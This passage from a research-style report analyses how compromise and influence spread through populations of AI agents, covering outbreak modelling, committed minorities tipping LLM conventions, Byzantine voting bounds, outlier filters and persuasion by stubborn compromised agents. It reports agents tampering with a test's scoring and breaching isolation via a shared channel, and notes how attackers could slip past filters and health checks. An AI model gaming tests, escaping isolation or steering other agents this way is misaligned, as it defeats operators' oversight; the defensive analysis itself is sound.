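The projection also assumes well-mixed contact, where any agent can meet any other. At 5% cleanup per cycle, an agent stays compromised for about 20 cycles and has around 100 contacts in that time, nearly all with different agents. An agent that always works with the same five partners, one of which compromised it, can compromise at most the other four. That may still be enough for the compromise to spread, so fixed partners often reduce an outbreak's speed more than its size. The steady growth in *Share-Borne AI Virus* shows how large the difference in speed can be, and a slower outbreak gives operators more time to respond.

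The projection largely leaves out defenders' responses, because it assumes they clean up the same 5% whether one agent is compromised or 30,000 are. In practice, operators who notice an outbreak can close a channel, withdraw a document or change a setting. Zhang and colleagues found that running an agent's tools in an isolated sandbox stopped every attempt in their tests. None of the 82 public configuration files they checked had the sandbox switched on, but operators could switch it on during an outbreak. The researchers also expect compromise to spread more slowly in real systems than in their tests, because people may notice odd requests and other messages compete for the agents' attention.

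The 40% figure for Kimi-K2.5, by contrast, understates spread because it counts only agents that also carried out the harmful action. A larger share, 55%, passed the compromise on, and using that figure raises the number of conversions per cycle from 2 to 2.75. Agents that pass on a compromise without doing anything harmful themselves are also harder to find.

Measured resistance also depends on the attacker's effort, so a model that resists today's attack may not resist one that someone has spent longer developing. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 109 trial runs to find an attack that spread among assistants running GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The second search still cost only about $200 in calls to the target model. The search against a stronger model, Grok 4.6, was abandoned after 571 runs, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant.

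The experiments provide good evidence that R can exceed one among agents that run a susceptible model with default settings and trust what they read. They do not support a forecast that 95% of a large, mixed population would be compromised. An operator can calculate R from the rate at which agents pass on a compromise, the number of contacts they have before cleanup, and the mix of models.

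## Committed minorities that overturn a shared convention

In the outbreaks described so far, each newly compromised agent could compromise others. A committed minority can overturn a population's convention without compromising any other agents. Its members always push the same option, while the other agents keep working as intended. The others may still switch to that option, because agents that need to coordinate do better when they match the agents they meet.

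A convention is a behaviour that is valuable mainly because others share it. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give the example of keeping left or right on a crowded pavement, where either side works if everyone picks the same one. AI agents need conventions too, such as a common file format or a rule for who goes first when two of them try to use the same resource. A large enough committed minority can overturn an established convention, although most mathematical models treat agreement as permanent once a population reaches it, as *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) notes.

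### The naming game

The standard model is the naming game, in which agents talk in pairs and try to agree on a word. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a version with two words, A and B. Each agent has a list that contains A, B or both, and every step works like this:

1. Chance picks a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, choosing at random if it has both.
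3. If the word is new to the listener, the listener adds it to its list.
4. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete the other word.

No agent aims for agreement across the whole population, but enough of these steps produce it.

Suppose 5% of the agents are committed to A and all the others have only B. When a committed agent speaks to a B agent, the listener ends up with both words. It then keeps whichever word is used in its next successful exchange. Nearly everyone it meets still uses B, so at first it is about 19 times as likely to keep B as to keep A.

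A larger minority creates more agents with both words, and these say A half the time, which helps the minority further. Let a, b and m be the shares of agents that have only A (not counting the committed ones), only B, and both, and let p be the committed share. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, the shares change at the rates

da/dt = −ab + m² + ma + (3/2)pm

db/dt = −ab + m² + mb − pb

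The last term in the second line represents B agents learning A as a second word from committed agents. The last term in the first line represents agents with both words dropping B, either after hearing A from a committed agent or after saying A to one.

When p is small, these equations have a steady state in which most agents still use B. That state disappears at

p* = 5/2 − (3/2)(∛(5 + √24) − 1)² − (3/2)(∛(5 − √24) − 1)² ≈ 9.8%

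Just below this threshold, about 65% of all agents have only B on their lists. Just above it, B dies out.

In a finite population, a chance run of meetings can overturn B even when the committed minority is below the threshold. The average wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. A committed minority of 8% might therefore tip a group of 50 fairly soon but would almost never tip a group of 10,000. Above the threshold, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population.

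The figure of 10% also assumes that everyone talks equally often. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that a committed minority needs only about a tenth as many agents if they are very active as it does if they are chosen at random. Dividing the population into separate communities made the old convention harder to overturn.

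### An experiment with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority could overturn a shared convention, using 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed both partners the same face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who entered the same alternative name in every round.

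In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the last round only 6% of the other participants, on average, used the new name. In the other five, confederates made up 25–31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other participants switched to it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The largest minority that failed to overturn the convention was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold for these groups lies between the two. This estimate comes from only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value.

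Memory probably explains much of the difference between the 10% and 25% thresholds. In the game that Xie and colleagues analysed, an agent converts after hearing the new name twice in a row. The participants behaved more as if they chose whichever name would have earned them the most over their last 12 or so rounds. A model using that rule predicted 80% of their choices, and its threshold for a large population is about 24%.

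Someone who follows this rule switches when more than half of the partners they remember used the new name. Suppose that 10% of partners are committed and all the others use the old name. A memory of four rounds then has about a 1 in 270 chance of containing a majority for the new name, while a memory of 12 rounds has only a 1 in 20,000 chance. If 25% are committed, the chances rise to 1 in 20 and 1 in 70. Longer memories therefore protect a convention, but the predicted threshold stays well below 50% even when people remember more than 100 rounds.

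### Language models lean towards one option

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with copies of a language model in place of people. For each choice, the model received the rules, the payoffs (100 points for a match, minus 50 for a mismatch) and a record of the agent's last few interactions. It then picked either the letter Q or M. Its instructions did not mention a wider group.

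The groups reached agreement without help, but they did not treat the two letters equally. With no history, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs. The preference appears only once agents have a history, so testing a single agent without one would not reveal it. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

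The researchers then started each group in full agreement on one letter and added agents committed to the other:

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Flint Ashery and colleagues report that the committed minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model. The range also depends on which letter was being overturned, since the 2% is for Q, which groups tend to abandon, and the 67% is for M, which they tend to adopt. Across the four models, overturning M took a minority of between 12.5% and 67%, and overturning Q took between none and 46%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned least towards M, which won 26 of 40 runs, and its thresholds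 for the two letters were equal.

These percentages are coarse because the groups were small. One agent is 4% of a group of 24, and the 2% figure only means that a single agent was enough in a group of 48. Each test had ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

### From 24 agents to thousands

Calling a language model for every choice is too expensive in a population of thousands. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by recording once how likely each model was to choose each word, given each memory an agent could have. With two words and a memory of up to five interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. Simulated agents then drew their choices from this table of probabilities, and the simulations agreed closely with groups of live models.

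In tests with eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", the size of the group affected which word won. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. In a large group, chance averages out, and the word the model leans towards (the "strong word") always wins if the group reaches agreement at all. For one pair with GPT-4o, the strong word won 63%, 72%, 98% and then 100% of runs as the group grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

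Baronchelli found that the critical fraction can rise or fall as a population grows, and settles at a stable value only above a certain population size. A threshold measured with 24 agents may therefore be too high or too low for 10,000.

Results from newer models do not yet suggest that larger groups are safer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how group opinion affected an agent's choice in groups of 20 to 500 agents running Gemma 3, Qwen3 or GPT-5 mini. In larger groups, the majority's influence was usually as strong or stronger, while the model's own bias tended to be weaker. Larger groups are therefore at least as likely to get stuck on an opinion that their members would not choose alone. These measurements are not critical fractions.

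### Easy one way, hard the other

When agents lean toward one of two options, a convention on the other can be very easy to overturn and very hard to restore. Baronchelli calculated the critical fraction of committed agents for every pair of eight emotion words, in both directions, for very large populations where any agent can meet any other. In populations running a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on output from its R1 model, a committed 3% was enough to move agreement from "sadness" to "joy", but moving it back took more than 63%.

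Other pairs were more balanced. Moving a population from "joy" to "anger" took a committed minority of 21%, and the reverse took 29%. In the most extreme case, a population that agreed on "trust" drifted to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could bring it back.

Removing the committed agents may not undo the change. With two options, the switch can often finish without them once enough other agents have the new word in their memories. An operator who removes the 3% after that point still ends up with a population that uses the new convention. Using committed agents to restore the old convention could require control of nearly two-thirds of the population, so resetting the agents' memories may be easier. The researchers created their starting states similarly, by giving every agent a history that contained only the old convention.

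### Indirect routes

A committed minority that is too small to move a population directly from convention A to convention B may still succeed in two steps, by way of a third convention, C. Suppose the direct move takes 30% of the agents, but moving the population from A to C takes only 8% and from C to B takes 12%. One committed group that promotes C and then B needs 12% of the population, enough for the harder step. If a different group carries out each step, the two groups need 20% in total.

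Baronchelli found that fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention needed fewer committed agents in total than pushing the population directly to the new convention, and the share was even lower for longer routes. Routes that saved agents were also rarer than they would have been if the same thresholds had been shuffled at random among the pairs of conventions. This is good news for operators, since a convention that is hard to overturn directly is usually hard to overturn indirectly too.

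The exceptions can still be serious, because some of them worked where a direct push needed a majority or was impossible for any group. They also usually went through the same few intermediate conventions, which an operator could watch or rule out.

Making a third word available, even if no agent promotes it, can change how many committed agents are needed to overturn a convention. It lowered the number in 15–40% of the combinations tested, depending on the model, and raised it in others. A threshold measured with two options may therefore not hold when agents have a third.

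### Where the committed agents sit

In all these experiments with language models, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues measured what happens when 10,000 agents can talk only to their neighbours in a network. They used the recorded tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with the same eleven word pairs.

They compared four networks. In the first, the well-mixed case, every agent was linked to every other. In the second, each agent was linked to four random partners. In the other two, every agent had at least four links and some had more. Links were spread nearly evenly across agents in one of these, with an average of 4.8 each, and very unevenly in the other, with an average of 8.6 and hubs of up to 100 links.

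For each word pair and direction, the researchers ran 200 simulations at each of several committed fractions until they had located, to within one percentage point, the fraction at which half the runs flipped. On the nearly even and the very uneven network, they chose the hubs, random agents, or the agents with the fewest links to be the committed ones. The table gives the median thresholds and the share of all link ends that the committed agents hold at those thresholds, which follows from how the links are distributed.

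| Position of committed agents | Uneven network: share of agents | Uneven network: share of link ends | Nearly even network: share of agents | Nearly even network: share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

The threshold on the uneven network varies more than thirteenfold with the committed agents' position when measured as a share of agents, but hardly varies when measured as a share of link ends. This is probably because each interaction in the simulation starts from a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 links has more than ten times as many conversations as an agent with four. To overturn a typical convention on this network, the committed agents had to hold about a sixth of the link ends, wherever they were.

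An operator who knows how often each agent talks to others can use this to convert a threshold for random placement into a threshold for hubs. The result is rough because individual word pairs can differ from the median. For one direction of change between "wife" and "husband" with QwQ-32B, the threshold was 7% of agents when the committed agents were hubs, 22% when they were placed at random and 39% when they were the least connected. Those agents held about 29%, 22% and 19% of link ends, so hubs were less effective than their number of links suggests.

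A check on whether hubs are running would not detect these, because they keep working and only repeat one word, unlike hubs that an attacker removes from a network.

### Why a well-mixed test can mislead

With the committed agents placed at random, the shape of the network made a further difference. "Preferred" in the table is the word that wins in a well-mixed population:

| Model | Convention to overturn | Four links each | Uneven network | Well mixed |
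|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 13% | 21% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 42% | 37% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 | Preferred | 31% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 | Other | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In sparser networks, a smaller committed minority could overturn the convention, in both directions for GPT-4o and Phi-4 and in one direction for QwQ-32B. An operator who tested Phi-4 agents in a well-mixed group might conclude that a convention can withstand a committed minority of 29%, when 13% would overturn it in a network where each agent has four partners.

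Chance clusters of committed agents are a likely cause. If 13% of agents are committed and everyone can meet everyone, each agent hears the new word from committed agents in about 13% of its conversations. If each agent instead has four fixed partners, about 8% of agents have at least two committed partners and hear the new word from them in at least half of their conversations. These agents can convert early and then influence their other partners.

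The pattern did not hold in the other three cases. Llama 3.1's preferred conventions were hardest to overturn on the sparsest network and easiest in the well-mixed population. Its other conventions were so fragile that the network made no measurable difference. QwQ-32B's preferred conventions were harder to overturn on some networks than on others, but in no consistent order. Passaro and colleagues therefore claim only that well-mixed tests can overstate robustness.

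A network can also change which word wins, though it rarely does. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, two had a different winner on some networks. With GPT-4o, "she" won every run in a large well-mixed population, but "he" won every run in a population of 100,000 agents with four links each.

### Conventions that collapse without an attacker

A population can abandon a convention without any committed minority. This happened in 15 of the conditions that Passaro and colleagues tested, all of which involved Llama 3.1 and began with agreement on "her" or on "short". The critical fraction in these conditions is zero, so searching for attackers would be a waste of time.

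In 27 other conditions, the committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population. Both extremes can occur with the same word pair. For "young" and "old" with QwQ-32B in a well-mixed population, the threshold was 0.3% in one direction and 99% in the other.

The model's lean can therefore have a far larger effect than any other factor in these experiments. For that pair, it moves the threshold across almost the whole possible range. Position in the network moves the median threshold from about 3% to 35%. The shape of the network at most roughly triples a model's median, except where the threshold is already close to zero. Memory is harder to compare because Passaro and colleagues fixed it at five interactions. An operator who can measure only one of these factors should measure the lean, in both directions, using agents that already have a history.

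### From word games to prices and reporting rules

The two words in these games are equally valuable, but real alternatives seldom are, which could affect when agents switch. In these games, an agent that expects a share x of its partners to use the new word scores an average of 150x − 50 points with the new word and 100 − 150x with the old one, so it gains by switching once x is above 50%.

If a match on the new word earns 150 points instead of 100, switching becomes the better choice once x is above 43%. If the payoffs stay equal but the agent loses 50 points each time it uses the new word, that threshold rises to 67%. With 25% of partners committed and a memory of 12 rounds, the higher reward makes a chance switch about four times as likely, raising the odds from 1 in 70 to 1 in 18. The penalty makes it about 36 times less likely, lowering the odds from 1 in 70 to roughly 1 in 2,500. These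 figures assume that agents follow the payoffs exactly, which language models do not.

A rule that agents must report every failed safety check resembles the case with the fine. Ye and Zino note that social norms, unlike pure conventions, often rely on actual or threatened punishment for those who break them. If the operator penalises silence, a minority that stays silent should find it harder to win over the rest than the minorities in the word games did. The operator can also write the rule into every agent's instructions, so that agents do not have to infer it from their partners. That protection weakens if the agents that check compliance are compromised too.

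Prices can behave differently from words. If sellers' agents have all settled on a high price, an agent that charges less may gain customers even if no other agent follows, so it has a reason to switch without any committed minority. An agent that raises its price alone may lose customers, so a minority that pushes prices up faces more resistance than one that pushes a new word. Baronchelli lists pricing agents, automated traders and communication protocols as systems where tipping could occur, but the experiments include none of them.

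Another problem is that the four models whose behaviour Flint and Passaro used date from 2024 and early 2025. The recorded tables contain only a model's immediate choice of word, because the instructions asked for the answer before the reasons. A current agent that reasons first might notice that some partners never adapt, and discount them. It might also follow the majority more closely. A provider can update a model at any time, which could change the lean and therefore every threshold.

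Every simulated population also ran on a single model, whereas an open platform would have a mixture. The studies are not independent, because Andrea Baronchelli, a mathematician at City St George's, University of London, is an author of the experiment with people and of all four naming-game studies with language models. Those four studies also use much the same instructions.

The percentages are therefore poor estimates for any particular deployment. The general findings probably transfer better: the threshold depends on which convention is replacing which, and committed agents have more influence if they take part in more conversations. These findings are most relevant to habits that agents develop among themselves and no operator has written down, such as where to leave files for one another or whose instructions to follow first.

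AI agents do develop shared conventions. According to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 and coordinated projects to tamper with the scoring of the test they were taking, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Baronchelli writes that agents in that incident were meant to run in isolation but found a shared channel and developed conventions for using it within hours. Neither study estimates how small a minority could have steered the agents towards or away from the tampering.

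## Compromised agents in a discussion or a vote

In the naming games, agents saw one another's choices but never argued about them. Many agent systems instead give several agents the same question and combine their answers. They may take a vote or hold a discussion, in which each agent reads the others' reasons and can change its mind. A fixed voting procedure can withstand a known number of compromised agents, whatever those agents do, but no such guarantee exists for a discussion.

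### Three generals and one traitor

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that two working computers cannot always outvote a faulty third, as engineers had once assumed they could. The vote fails when the faulty computer tells the other two different things. In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold the result as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. The generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

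Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one of them may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander's order, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. He has to obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. Therefore no rule can prevent a treacherous commander from making two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

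Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of his three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true reports each. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

In general, a group of n agents can withstand f traitors only if

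n ≥ 3f + 1

The proof builds on the fact that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three could cope with one, because each of the three could play the parts of two generals. Six generals therefore cannot cope with two traitors.

Four agents can therefore withstand one traitor, seven can withstand two and 100 can withstand 33. Six can withstand only one, the same as four. The original procedure takes nine messages to pass on one order among four generals and 156 among seven, although later protocols need far fewer.

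The guarantee assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing, and that every agent can contact every other. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) explains that in sparser networks, the number of traitors must also be less than half the connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. Removing G alone splits the ten-agent network used earlier, so its agents cannot be sure of agreeing if even one of them is compromised.

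Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants compare them, see that he is a traitor and follow a default agreed in advance, such as retreat. This works for any number of traitors, but it only ensures that the loyal generals agree on what the commander ordered. If the group decides by majority, the honest agents still have to outnumber the compromised ones. With f compromised agents, that takes 2f + 1 agents in total, the number that Pease and colleagues give for systems with signatures.

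### When honest agents disagree

Agreement does not make a decision correct. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither option can be called bad. Agents answering a hard question may be just as divided, but one of their answers is still wrong, and a few compromised agents could tip the vote towards it.

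Suppose a share h of the honest agents votes for the right answer and every other agent, honest or compromised, votes for the same wrong one. The right answer loses its majority once the compromised share exceeds

p* = 1 − 1/(2h)

| Honest agents that vote for the right answer | Critical fraction |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

A system without signatures is subject to both limits, and the lower one applies. When more than 75% of the honest agents support the same answer, the lower limit is the one-third bound. Below 75%, disagreement among the honest agents reduces the limit further. An average over many questions can hide this. If the honest agents are unanimous on most questions but split 55 to 45 on a few, compromising 10% of all agents is enough to change the result on those few.

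### Averaging with suspicious neighbours

Some groups of agents have to agree on a number, such as a price or a sensor reading, when each agent hears only from its neighbours. A simple method is for every agent to repeatedly average its own value with its neighbours' values and adopt the result. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) notes that a single agent can defeat this method by never changing its value, because all the others eventually move to that value.

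One remedy is for each agent to ignore extreme values. Of its neighbours' values, it discards up to F of the highest that are above its own and up to F of the lowest that are below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. For example, an agent at 10 might have neighbours at 9, 11, 12 and 50. Plain averaging moves it to 18.4. With F = 1, it discards 9 and 50 and moves to 11.

The method requires every honest agent to have at most F compromised neighbours, so the limit applies to each agent's neighbourhood rather than to the whole population. Suppose 1,000 agents have ten neighbours each and F is 2. Three compromised agents (0.3%) exceed the limit if they share an honest neighbour, but up to 166 (nearly 17%) can stay within it if no honest agent is linked to more than two of them.

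If ten of the 1,000 agents are compromised at random, about four honest agents will have two or more compromised neighbours, so F = 1 is too low. With F = 2, there is roughly a 90% chance that no honest agent has more than two compromised neighbours.

Raising F can also prevent agreement, because agents then discard more honest values. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. If F is 2 and one group starts at one value and the other at a different value, every agent discards both values it receives from the other group. The groups never agree, even with no compromised agents, although splitting the network would require removing five agents.

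The network therefore needs a property that LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Being (2F + 1)-robust guarantees agreement when compromised agents send the same value to all their neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to check whether a large network has this property, but a network that has it is easy to build. For F = 2, an operator can start with nine agents that are all linked to one another and connect each new agent to at least five existing ones.

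In a simulation with 14 agents, LeBlanc and colleagues compromised the one with the most links. Under plain averaging, it pulled the others outside the range of their starting values. The filter prevented this, but the compromised agent could still steer the others to any value inside that range by holding that value from the start. The filter therefore protects well when all the honest starting values are acceptable, but much less well when some are harmful.

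### Persuasion falls outside the guarantee

The one-third rule applies when loyal generals follow a fixed procedure for counting messages, so a traitor's report counts as one report however well he argues. An agent built on a language model judges how much weight to give each argument, so a compromised agent can change what honest agents believe before anyone votes.

Suppose two of seven agents are compromised, which is within the limit, and all five honest agents start with the right answer. If the compromised agents persuade two of the five during the discussion, the wrong answer gets four of the seven votes, and the voting procedure, working as designed, gives everyone the wrong answer.

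Signatures do not help, because the compromised agent's messages are genuine. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Samira Abedini, a researcher at the German security institute CISPA, explains that such an agent only keeps arguing for its position through the normal channels, without taking over the other agents or altering their instructions. A company might set up its own agent this way to gain an advantage on a platform it shares with other companies.

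A system can avoid the problem by collecting votes before any discussion. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. Earlier work reviewed in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found no significant difference between debate and independent answers when both used the same method to combine answers. But some tasks need discussion, such as those where each agent holds a different part of the information.

### Can language-model agents agree at all?

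In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a task with nothing at stake. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of these numbers. In every round, the agents proposed a number, explained their choice and voted on whether to stop, which required a two-thirds majority.

With no compromised agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often (46.6%) than groups of 16 (33.3%). The larger model's success rate was 75.4% when its instructions did not mention traitors and 59.1% when they warned that there might be some, even though there were none.

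Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four compromised agents to eight honest ones that ran the larger model. Even one compromised agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. The critical fraction may therefore be much lower for a system that must act by a deadline than for one that can wait.

The stopping rule probably explains part of this. With four compromised agents in a group of 12, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop, so one hesitant agent can keep the game going. With one compromised agent in a group of nine, the group can still stop if two honest agents hesitate. The compromised agents in these tests also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not tell different agents different things, as the traitor does in the three generals problem.

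Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using a small Llama model. In theory, 15 honest agents can withstand seven compromised ones. They then gave the agents a version of the filter that removes the six highest and six lowest proposals before an agent sees them:

| Compromised agents | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
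| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the effect is large. The unfiltered groups failed with far fewer compromised agents than would make agreement impossible, so the failures came from the agents' judgement and not from the number of compromised agents. The filter helped even when no agent was compromised. The test was an easy one, though, because the compromised agents pushed towards the ends of the scale and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas expect that a compromised agent could get past it by proposing values within the honest agents' range.

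Written answers have no highest or lowest value, so in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) adapted the filter. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, drops up to F of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. They compared this with an earlier method in which agents report their confidence. The test groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one compromised agent that always claimed complete confidence.

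On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent linked to every other, one compromised agent in seven cut the strong agents' accuracy from 85% to 17% under the earlier method. When agents did their own scoring, accuracy hardly changed (83% before and 82% after). The questions all had a definite right answer that a strong model could check, and agents are likely to be worse at scoring answers that are a matter of opinion.

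All these tests are small, and the models in the two number games are far weaker than the best available at the end of 2026. Stronger models may agree more reliably. The success rates therefore can't be used as estimates for a current system, but they show that a group can fail when the share of compromised agents is well below the one-third limit.

### A model of persuasion

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the paper by Abedini and colleagues, describes discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for groups of people. An agent's view is the probability it gives to each possible answer. Its prior is the view it held before the discussion. In every round, the agent's new view is

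γ × prior + (1 − γ)α × current view + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × average view of its peers

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, or how strongly it holds on to its prior, and α is its resistance to changing its current view. If γ is one third and α is one half, the agent gives equal weight to its prior, its current view and the average view of its peers. An agent that began 90% sure of an answer, is now 60% sure and has peers who average 30% will stay at 60%, the mean of the three.

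If the honest agents are fully agreeable (γ = 0), the rule reduces to averaging. One compromised agent that never changes its view then persuades all the others, because they give no weight to their priors. This happens even if they give the compromised agent's view only a small positive weight.

The gap between the honest agents and the compromised one can take a long time to close, however. If all agents are linked, pay equal attention to their peers and have an α of one half, the gap shrinks by 10% per round in a group of six, leaving about a third of it after ten rounds. In a group of 100, it shrinks by only 0.5% per round, so 95% remains after ten rounds and it takes about 137 rounds to halve. A limit on the number of rounds therefore protects a large group much better than a small one.

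Any stubbornness above zero changes the outcome, because the pull of the prior grows as an agent moves away from it. The agent comes to rest where the two pulls balance, and its final view is

(1 − ψ) × prior + ψ × average view of its peers

The peer pull ψ depends on both traits:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

With equal weights for the three parts, ψ is 0.5. Even a much smaller amount of stubbornness helps. If γ is only 0.1 and α is 0.5, ψ is 0.82, and the honest agents in a fully linked group of six move 47% of the way to the compromised agent's view instead of all the way. In a group of 100, they move 4% of the way.

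The drawback is that the honest agents no longer fully agree with each other, since each keeps part of its own prior. A stubborn group may need a final vote to reach a decision.

### One attacker's share of the outcome

The paper defines an attacker's share of the outcome as the weight of its view in the final average over all agents, including the attacker. This share depends on the attacker's position. The following calculation uses a group of six agents, a peer pull of 0.5 and equal attention to all peers.

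In a star network, every agent talks only to a central hub. If the hub is compromised, the other five agents hear only from the hub, and each moves halfway to its view. The attacker's share is then (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.58.

When all the agents are connected, each honest agent gives a fifth of its attention to the attacker and four-fifths to the other honest agents, who have also moved. If x is how far each honest agent moves, x = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8x), so x = 0.17. The attacker's share is (1 + 5 × 0.17)/6, or 0.31.

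If the attacker is a leaf, one of the five outer agents in a star, it can reach the others only through an honest hub. The hub moves 12.5% of the way towards the attacker's position, and the other four agents move half as far. The attacker's share is (1 + 0.125 + 4 × 0.0625)/6, or about 0.23.

The same calculation for 100 agents gives very different results for two of the three positions:

| Attacker's position | Share of outcome, 6 agents | Average move of honest agents, 6 agents | Share of outcome, 100 agents | Average move of honest agents, 100 agents |
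|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.58 | 50% | 0.51 | 50% |
| All connected | 0.31 | 17% | 0.02 | 1% |
| Leaf | 0.23 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.3% |

In the group of six, the attacker's own view counts for a sixth of the average, so it accounts for 0.17 of every share. The columns for the honest agents leave this out, so they are a better measure of persuasion.

Adding agents reduces an attacker's share of the outcome unless the attacker is the hub or keeps the others' attention as the group grows. In a large star, a compromised hub controls more than half of the outcome whenever the peer pull is above 0.5, however many agents there are, so it belongs on the list of components that can bring down the system alone. In a fully connected group of 100, an attacker that holds a fifth of everyone's attention has a 0.18 share of the outcome instead of 0.02.

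### A critical fraction for discussions

The model can also answer the question for several attackers. Suppose that a share p of a large, fully connected group is compromised and pushes one answer, while all honest agents start out certain of another. The average view of the whole group tips to the attackers' answer when p exceeds

p* = (1 − ψ) / (2 − ψ)

The honest agents' own views tip when p exceeds (1 − ψ)/ψ, which is a stricter definition of failure.

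| Peer pull | Average view of the group tips | Honest agents' own views tip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Never |
| 0.5 | 33% | Never |
| 0.8 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1% |

With a peer pull of zero, the agents simply vote, and the critical fraction is the usual one half. At a peer pull of 0.5 it is 33%, which matches the Byzantine bound only by coincidence. Above 0.9, small changes in peer pull change the critical fraction a lot, so it can be a few per cent or less in a population of very agreeable agents.

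An operator can estimate an agent's peer pull, ψ, by letting it talk for several rounds with peers whose views stay fixed, then measuring what share of the gap between its view and theirs it closes. The estimate may depend on the question, because an agent that is sure of its answer may yield less than one that is guessing.

### Experiments with one attacker

The researchers tested the model on groups of four to eight agents, one of them compromised, using six language models. The agents discussed 200 multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing the right software tool. The compromised agent defended a wrong answer throughout.

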